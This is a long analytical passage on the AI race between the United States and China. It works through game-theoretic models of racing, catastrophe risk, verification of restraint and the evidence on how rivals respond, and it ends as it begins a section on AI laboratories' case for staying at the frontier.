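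American officials have said much of this in public. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called it "imperative" to win the race. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

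In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner added an argument about safety, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, while one level with its rival may feel it can't risk the delay. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study, in which case slowing AI down would slow their work too.

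Other advocates doubt that China would hold back in return. Replying to calls for a pause, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole warned in *Stop the AI Pause* that a unilateral halt might erode the advantages democracies already had. They recalled that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its own programme. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), published later by Orrell's think tank, the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that the country might pause, but only if it also gets serious about securing Chinese restraint. An opinion piece in The Washington Times puts China three to six months behind and concludes that, with a gap that small, any American hesitation helps China.

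Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive a country's AI policy. A country can want to stay ahead without racing in this sense. AEI's *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI* (2026) recommends keeping the American lead through competitive markets and the world's best talent. A government could do that and still put strict limits on the most dangerous systems.

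### The table and its hidden premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the racers' view in a table. The numbers are our payoffs, and they are meant mainly to show the order of the outcomes:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better in both columns, so it dominates. The rival's table looks the same, so both sides race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why advocates can regret a race and still recommend joining it. (Researchers have also built formal models of the race, among them Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*.)

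The dominance argument works only if the rival is equally likely to race whether or not we do. The prisoners in the original story sit in separate cells and can't react to each other, but two countries that spend years building data centres can see and react to what the other is doing. Suppose the rival would race with probability 0.1 if we held back and 0.9 if we raced. Taking the racers' own payoffs at face value, holding back has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, and racing has one of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. This result doesn't depend on the two countries being alike, because our choice causally affects the rival's.

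The table also combines the value of winning with the danger of the technology. Someone who fills in each cell by imagining how it would go if nothing went wrong implicitly assumes that the total risk is the same in all four.

### Adding the danger and the rival's response

Here is an invented example that keeps the danger separate. The catastrophe is worth 0.

| | Value if safe | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value |
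|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 | 0.30 | 56 |
| Only we race | 100 | 0.20 | 80 |
| Only the rival races | 60 | 0.20 | 48 |
| Neither races | 90 | 0.05 | 85.5 |

The values in the safe branch form a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better by 20 if the rival races and by 10 if it doesn't. If the chance of catastrophe were the same in every row, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival does.

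In expected value, racing is still better by 8 if the rival races, but it is worse by 5.5 if the rival holds back. Racing therefore no longer dominates, even if the rival ignores what we do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to. A conditional comparison can make a trust dilemma look like a prisoner's dilemma.

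It may still be the better choice. If the rival races with a probability of 0.6 whatever we do, then

EU(race) = 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 80 = 65.6

EU(hold back) = 0.6 × 48 + 0.4 × 85.5 = 63

With these values, racing is the better choice whenever the fixed probability is above about 41%. A government that has good evidence for a probability that high, and has included the danger in its calculation, commits no fallacy by racing.

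Now suppose that our racing raises the rival's probability of racing to 0.95, while it stays at 0.6 if we hold back. The score for racing falls to 0.95 × 56 + 0.05 × 80 = 57.2, and holding back still scores 63. Any increase from 0.6 to above 0.71 would have reversed the ranking. Racing still looks better if we count only the futures that avoid catastrophe. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.705 if we race and 0.86 if we hold back, so the average value of those futures is 57.2 / 0.705, or about 81, if we race, and 63 / 0.86, or about 73, if we hold back.

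The size of the response is only half of what we need to know:

| Rival's chance of racing if we hold back | Rival's chance of racing if we race | Hold back | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 63 | 65.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 63 | 57.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 55.5 | 65.6 |

In the third row the rival responds to us, but it is so likely to race anyway that we should race too. When the figure in the first column is above about 79%, racing is better even if it makes the rival certain to race. The case for racing is much stronger in the last row, where the rival speeds up when we slow down, perhaps because it sees a chance to overtake us.

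Much also depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win. In the example, that outcome is worth 60 if there is no catastrophe, but someone who expects permanent totalitarian rule might put it at 20. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, racing is better for anyone who puts it below about 48. Such a person can agree that racing provokes the rival and still want to race.

### Whether racing makes the rival race

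Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race no matter what, but they think no real opponent is like that. A country that races gives its opponents reason to fear being dominated, and may also wrongly convince them that mutual restraint is impossible. A country that holds back can use diplomacy or threats to discourage its opponent from racing, so racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They acknowledge that their payoff tables don't capture the effect on opponents' beliefs.

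Beliefs about a rival can change policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American officials came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to the first country to have it. Combined with the existing rivalry with China, these beliefs led to a strategy of getting there first. Chinese officials could reason the same way after listening to American ones, though we can't tell from this argument about incentives how large the effect would be.

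Our pace can also affect the rival's progress without changing its intentions. Companies can train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), or a government can steal the stronger model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only level 5 would stop a determined attack by a leading state, and say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3. If part of China's progress comes from copying American models, American advances help China advance too, and an American slowdown would slow China somewhat.

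### What the winner would get

A decisive advantage may require a long lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. Theft makes a long lead hard to keep, and a rival that saw one developing might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Very fast progress could open a wide gap, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

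An article in Lawfare argues that military competition in AI has no finish line, so a temporary lead brings little reward unless the leading country uses it to disable its rival permanently. Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long.

In their table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the prize is uncertain. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it ties with holding back at 3 if the rival holds back and beats it by 1 to 0 if the rival races. If the rival holds back, holding back too becomes the better choice only when they raise the payoff for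 mutual restraint to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

They could have gone further by also raising the loser's payoff, which they leave at 0. If winning is worth less because the winner can't dominate the loser, then losing is less terrible too. In the invented example, suppose that in the safe branch racing alone is worth 90 instead of 100, and holding back alone is worth 75 instead of 60. Holding back then scores 60 against 56 if the rival races, and 85.5 against 72 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on the belief that a small lead would be decisive.

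### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) grants that belief and argues that it makes racing self-defeating. It assumes that the first state with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence. China might steal the results, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack.

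The United States could avoid a Chinese attack if China didn't realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be so enormous that they would be hard to hide. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

The same assumption makes it more likely that the developers would lose control. To defeat every other military, including those with slightly older AI, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a country that raced to protect democracy might lose its own by winning. This danger mostly makes winning less valuable,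 whereas war and loss of control make catastrophe more likely.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing looks rational. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. The reasoning is valid, since it compares the risk under each act, but it leaves out other dangers. If building also carried a separate risk of war of more than about 11%, the total risk would exceed 20% and holding back would be better.

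"Self-defeating" is still too strong. Katzke and Futerman model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Their argument shows that both countries should prefer mutual restraint, but a country that expects the other to race needs a further reason to hold back. Their critique also applies less to someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, because a smaller advantage gives China less reason to attack. It also gives the United States less reason to fear coming second.

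Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: the rival might win, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to a preventive attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power would hesitate to strike another over data centres. But they think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that both sides could enter a war expecting to win, because AI is harder to count than missiles.

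Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety amounts, in the example, to claiming that the chance of catastrophe is low when only we race. If that chance were 0.10 instead of 0.20, racing alone would score 90, compared with 85.5 for mutual restraint, and racing would dominate again. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would use its lead for safety. A simpler problem is that the plan requires a lead. If our racing makes the rival race with probability 0.95, we rarely race alone, and the extra safety raises the score for racing only from 57.2 to 57.7.

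### Whether restraint would hold

The obvious reply is that nobody could tell whether China was holding back. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects an AI treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Katzke and Futerman discuss the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's general explanation of why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning things that endanger its security. This is hardest when a technology's civilian uses look like its military ones and when it is spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

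AI in general has both problems. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would have neither, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would yet depend on its product. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Verification might therefore work for some years and then stop.

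How reliable verification has to be depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman use illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. On these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that the other will, so even poor verification would be enough. In the invented example, the threshold is 59% if the rival's conduct is fixed. If racing alone is safe enough to be better than mutual restraint, as Aschenbrenner hoped, each side gains by cheating even when it trusts the other, so the agreement needs penalties as well as inspectors.

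With inspectors, we can also hold back and start racing only if the rival does. If detection is instant, this scores 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 85.5 = 67.8 in the example, which beats racing at 65.6 even though the rival ignores what we do. But detection is never instant, and if the late start reduces the 56 to less than about 52.3, racing from the outset is better. AEI demands something close to this conditional restraint in its commentary on slowing down.

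The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state may speed up in secret after promising to stop. This is a serious precedent, but the treaty had no inspections, so the case is better evidence about unverified promises than about monitored ones. An agreement between two countries also wouldn't bind the others. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, so the 0.05 chance of catastrophe when neither side races could be too low.

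Threats might also keep a rival from racing. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give another state dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about it. It might give states more time, but if cyberattacks stopped working, states would have only missiles left, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report.

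Some precautions don't depend on the rival's restraint. No country benefits if another loses control of its AI, so a country can share what it learns about safety, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If both sides raced and such sharing reduced the chance of catastrophe from 0.30 to 0.20, the outcome would be worth 64 instead of 56.

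### Evidence on how rivals respond

To choose between the rows of the response table, we would need to know how China's pace would change if America's changed. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't address that question.

One question is whether China is racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments showed a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if talk of a race takes hold. American policy hasn't been consistent. Babic and Wong (2026), who call the "AI race" a misnomer, note that in December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee.

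China may not be racing despite years of American talk about winning, but that doesn't prove such talk won't provoke it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the United States hasn't truly been racing either, and if they are right, nobody has yet seen how China would respond to a full American race. Any secret programmes would also be missing from the public record.

According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, four American companies plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over $53 billion in three years. On average, each American company would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba, so China isn't matching American spending. But Brookings also says that export controls on chips and a shortage of capital hold Chinese laboratories back. The figures therefore don't show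 whether China is unwilling to match America or unable to.

The gap in capability seems to have narrowed anyway. An analyst quoted in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* said that people used to put China about seven months behind, compared with the three to six months reported in The Washington Times. These estimates are rough and may not refer to the same gap. Rosen (2026), in *Our AI Race with China*, attributes part of the narrowing to China taking American technology. Chinese companies may be working harder because of American progress, copying it, or using discoveries that are available to everyone. Only the first would be the kind of response that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, although copying also makes China's progress depend on America's.

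In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and China's foreign ministry replied by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". This reply is weak evidence that China would reject restraint. Castillo and Chan report that Amodei had also called for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, and the ministry was answering a question about both proposals. It was also responding to an essay rather than to an actual slowdown by the United States.

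Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes the talks as covering risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. In November the American treasury secretary said that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The agreement makes it harder to claim that China won't discuss the dangers, but talks require little commitment, and a country can keep racing while it holds them.

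Better evidence would come if one country slowed down for its own reasons, perhaps after an accident, and outsiders could then track the other country's chip purchases and large training runs. If the first country didn't have its own reasons, it would be hard to tell whether the second was reacting to the first or both were reacting to the same news.

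## Race models in which a shared catastrophe stops deterring

A country that joins a race because its rival will race anyway still has to count the danger that racing adds. In some formal models of the race, however, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect what each racer should do, so each can correctly ignore it, and together they take a risk that none would accept alone.

If that is right, a racer who plans only for the safe branch isn't making a mistake. Ignoring the catastrophe is sound if it is equally likely and equally bad whatever the racer does. The models differ on whether a race meets those conditions.

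### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much later work builds on this model. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's utility is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

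Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain falls to the level of the cost, at

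s = μ / (e × n)

or they choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5. Each then has an expected utility of 0.25, when both could have had 0.5 by being completely safe, but neither can do better by being more careful alone. Five teams choose 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. Extra teams make things worse because a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. The more rivals it has, the less often that happens, while the extra chance of winning that it gets from cutting corners stays the same.

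Armstrong and colleagues also found that information usually raises the risk. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, so the winner is reckless if every team happens to be weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, and it cuts safety whenever the two are close. However, extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

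This model gives the disaster a utility of 0, but the zero is arbitrary, and making the disaster worse has the same effect as reducing enmity. Suppose the disaster has a utility of −D instead. The gain from winning instead of losing is still s × e, because at a given level of safety a disaster is equally likely whoever wins. The expected loss from lower safety rises from ε/n to ε × (1 + D)/n, so equilibrium safety is μ × (1 + D)/(e × n). In the example with five teams and 80% risk, a disaster with a utility of −1 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and one with a utility of −4 raises it to 1. A worse disaster therefore deters these teams, because each can make its own AI safer.

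### The cancellation effect

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that larger stakes don't deter developers at all in a race to deploy AGI. In a simple version, two developers are ready to deploy. The first to deploy gets W and the other gets L, unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability p and costs each of them D.

Deploy first: (1 − p) × W − p × D

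Follow: (1 − p) × L − p × D

The last term is the same in both lines, so deploying first is better by (1 − p) × (W − L), whatever D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If p is 0.3, W is 100, L is 0 and D is 1,000, deploying first scores −230 and following scores −300. Each developer therefore deploys, although each expects a net loss. Doubling D makes the scores −530 and −600, and the gap is still 70.

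If the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, this reasoning is correct. The branch-probability term is zero, so the conditional comparison identifies the better act, though it doesn't show that both options are terrible.

Now suppose that waiting would cut the risk to 0.2, perhaps because the rival would take longer and use the time for safety work. Following then scores −200, which is better than −230. Deploying first is better by 70 − 1,000 × r, where r is the amount by which waiting lowers the risk, so waiting is better if it lowers the risk by more than seven percentage points. The larger the catastrophe, the lower this threshold, and if D were 10,000 it would be 0.7 percentage points. The catastrophe therefore cancels out of the comparison only if waiting has no effect on the risk.

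A third possibility is that neither developer deploys. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives this outcome a value of 0 for both sides. A developer whose rival is holding back then compares 0 with the expected value of deploying, (1 − p) × W − p × D, and should hold back too if p is above W / (W + D). If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. In the example above it is about 9%, well below the assumed risk of 30%, so two developers who trusted each other would both wait. The value of L doesn't affect the threshold, because neither developer comes second if neither deploys.

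Tan leaves this outcome out of the comparison because he is describing a race that has already begun, in which the opponent accelerates by default. This is the strongest form of the familiar premise that a rival will build the system anyway, because it assumes that the rival will deploy now and that its system will be just as dangerous as ours.

### The suicide region

In the full version, deploying costs the leader an investment I, the prize is V, and the follower receives a share S of it. The chance of catastrophe is p = e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research, λ is the speed at which that research reduces the risk, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The payoffs are

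Leader: (1 − p) × (1 − S) × V − p × D − I

Follower: (1 − p) × S × V − p × D

The risk falls over time. If three years of research reduce it to 0.3, a fourth reduces it to about 0.2. But Tan compares leading with following at the same moment, so p is the same in both lines. The comparison therefore leaves out a benefit of restraint, which is that a developer who delayed the first deployment by a year would make everyone safer.

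Setting the payoffs equal gives the trigger, the prize above which a developer would rather lead than follow:

V = I / ((1 − 2S) × (1 − p))

Setting the leader's payoff to zero gives the break-even prize, above which deploying is worthwhile in itself:

V = (I + p × D) / ((1 − S) × (1 − p))

Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", because a developer in it deploys at an expected loss. With p = 0.3, I = 10 and S = 0, the numbers are:

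| Cost of catastrophe (D) | Trigger | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 100 | 14 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 443 |
| 2,000 | 14 | 871 |

The region therefore grows with D, even though D cancels out of the decision to lead. When the catastrophe is worse, developers deploy for the same prizes as before, but more of those prizes are too small to justify the risk. Tan notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction. This is consistent with the model, but the model doesn't predict it, because a higher D doesn't change which prizes developers will deploy for.

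In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace. Waiting is then worth 0, and the prize needed to justify a first strike is (I + p × D) / (1 − p), which rises with D. This is also the break-even prize for AGI when S is 0. In these equations, deterrence differs from a suicidal race only in what happens to a player who waits. Reliable monitoring can therefore help, as Tan accepts. A developer that knows its rival is years from being able to deploy can wait until the prize passes the break-even point, but the rush to deploy returns when the rival gets close.

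He also predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race, because it would mainly persuade people that D is large. It would presumably also raise their estimate of p, which does not cancel, but raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 only moves the trigger from 14 to 25. A disaster could change the comparison completely if it convinced developers that waiting makes AI safer or that their rivals would now stop.

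D also matters again if the two systems are not equally dangerous. Suppose the risk is 0.3 if we deploy and 0.4 if the rival does. Following now scores −400, so the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. The extra 100 is D multiplied by the difference in risk, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Here a larger catastrophe gives us more reason to race. Both developers may reason this way, but they can't both be right that their own system is safer. If we thought the rival's risk was only 0.2, following would score −200, and a larger catastrophe would give us more reason to let the rival go first.

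### Making the leader pay, or share

One way to close the suicide region is to fine a developer that deploys an unsafe system. The follower doesn't pay the fine, so it doesn't cancel. With S = 0, the trigger becomes

V = (I + p × fine) / (1 − p)

A fine of 1,000, equal to D, raises the trigger from 14 to 443, which is the break-even prize. Tan puts the required fine at 2D, but that is what it takes to reach 871, the prize for which a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait. A fine of D is enough to close the region as he defines it. (Once the fine is included, a developer at the new trigger still expects to lose 300, exactly as much as it would lose by following.)

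Nobody could collect a fine after human extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers post collateral in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In his equation, developers pay the fine only with probability p. If they were certain to forfeit their collateral, they would need to post only p × D, or 300 in the example, for the same effect. Even this is far beyond any company's means if D is the cost of global ruin. Tan thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive.

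The alternative is to share the prize, for instance through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to giving part of its gains to others. If the two developers split the prize equally, the leader gains nothing by being first and still pays I, so neither wants to lead. Anything much short of an equal split does surprisingly little. With a 40% share for the follower, the trigger is 71 and the break-even prize is 738. The region closes only when

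S = p × D / (I + 2 × p × D)

which is 49.2% in the example. Since D has no influence on the choice between leading and following, sharing has to remove almost the whole advantage of being first. A winner that dominated everyone else would also have to keep its promise.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some support to targeting the prize. In his illustrative model, a catastrophe can start at any laboratory, so each laboratory can reduce only part of the danger by slowing down. Three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms top human experts in every scientific field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of that gap in risk, or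 69% if the risk under competition is 25% instead of 75%. These shares are smaller if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates.

### When the rival might hold back

Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, have a model that contains both the cancellation and ordinary deterrence. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has only a chance x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, our payoffs are:

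| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| We keep to baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| We accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

In the right-hand column, c cancels, so accelerating is better by 24 however large c is. In the left-hand column, c reduces only the payoff from accelerating. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 24 and a trust dilemma if c is above 24. The general threshold is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), the value of the extra chance of being first.

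Larger stakes therefore make restraint possible, but the countries may still race. Even if c were 1,000, two accelerating countries would each score −940, and a country that stopped alone would do worse, at −964. This follows from the assumption that one accelerating country causes the entire danger, even if the careful country gets to AGI first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might add to the danger. If it added more than 24 to the cost, a country would do better to keep to the baseline even if its rival accelerated.

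They also let the race run over many rounds, each with some chance of AGI and with ordinary returns from AI until then. Suppose the chance is 10% per round and c is 10, so that accelerating alone gains 14 if AGI arrives. If each country has to choose one pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable only if its ordinary returns are at least 1.6 higher per round than those from accelerating alone. If the countries can change pace, each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. When AGI is unlikely in any given round, this threat is enough to sustain restraint as long as mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual acceleration. The threat works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

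### When a careful winner is a safer winner

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a sufficiently bad catastrophe can make it right to hold back even against a rival that is racing. Two countries each choose whether to race or pause on superintelligence. "Pausing" here means a slow and careful approach, since a country that pauses can still win. The chance of losing control is 15% if a country that raced gets there first and zero if a country that paused does. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of this kind. The surveys roughly indicate the overall danger, but not how much racing adds to it.

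Four other quantities matter: the gap in capability between the countries, the winner's advantage, the cost C of losing control, and uncertainty about the technology. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 3 means that losing control is as far below zero as three safe wins are above it. For equally capable countries with low uncertainty and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas give these payoffs:

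| C | Both pause | Only we race | Both race | Only we pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

At C = 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. At C = 3, each country should do what it expects the other to do, which they call Trust. At C = 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, which they call Safe Harmony. Preemption changes to Trust at about C = 1.6, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about C = 8.9.

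C doesn't cancel here because the winner's precautions determine the risk. If the rival is pausing, we would win 82% of the time by racing, and 15% of those wins would end in catastrophe, so pausing lowers the risk by about 12 percentage points. If the rival is racing, it will probably win once we pause, so pausing lowers the risk only from 15% to about 12%. It would also cut our chance of winning from 50% to 18%. Pausing against a racing rival can still be worthwhile, but only if the catastrophe is much worse than it would need to be to justify pausing against a rival that is also pausing.

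The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway. The country behind should race, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Both countries race when C is below that range and pause when it is above.

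A smaller prize and more uncertainty both make pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, equally capable countries can sustain a mutual pause when C is above 0.8, rather than 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because racing then gives a 68% chance of beating a paused rival instead of 82%. Uncertainty here means how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it.

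They conclude that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes suggest that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. But C measures that cost relative to the value of winning, so if governments have also come to value winning more, C may not have risen.

The disagreement with Tan is partly about timing. He considers the last moment of a race, when two finished systems are equally dangerous and one is about to be deployed. Roussel et al. and Armstrong et al. consider an earlier stage, when a developer can still choose how carefully to build. Someone who uses the cancellation effect to defend years of racing has to explain why nothing the developer does in those years would make its own system safer or slow its rival.

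### When rivals can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with assumptions close to Tan's. Two firms develop a technology, the risk depends only on the more advanced firm's progress, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm that stops while its equally advanced rival continues gives up profits without making anyone safer. When the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

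If each firm immediately sees when the other has stopped, the race cannot go past the point where a firm left alone at the frontier would rather stop than take further risks. At that point, either firm can stop first, knowing that the other will follow. Its restraint then removes all the remaining risk, although it would have removed none if the rival had been unable to see it.

When firms are slow to find out, this reasoning can fail, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster strikes are both possible. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because each firm is then tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

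Armstrong and colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model learned about one another's capabilities and then chose only once, so they couldn't respond to one another's restraint. Although telling a rival how close the race is can encourage it to cut corners, it can have a reason to stop if we show it that we have stopped.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. They find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Greater danger therefore deters racing, but secrecy weakens the effect. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a longer delay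 lets a firm that stops cooperating build a bigger lead before its rival can react.

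## Judging a laboratory's case for staying at the frontier

Several of the companies building the most powerful AI systems warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe, but keep building them. They usually argue that somebody will build them anyway, so careful developers should be among the leaders. Governments argue similarly about foreign rivals, but a laboratory often adds that its own presence makes a catastrophe less likely. This is at least the right kind of claim, because it is about the probability of a catastrophe. Whether it is true depends largely on how much the laboratory speeds up everyone else.

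### The premise that powerful AI is coming regardless

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives an early version of the case. The company argued that some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that many safety methods work only on large models, and that showing large models are dangerous would require large models. Some of this research also requires more access than one company normally gives another, so a safety-minded organisation would have to build its own models.

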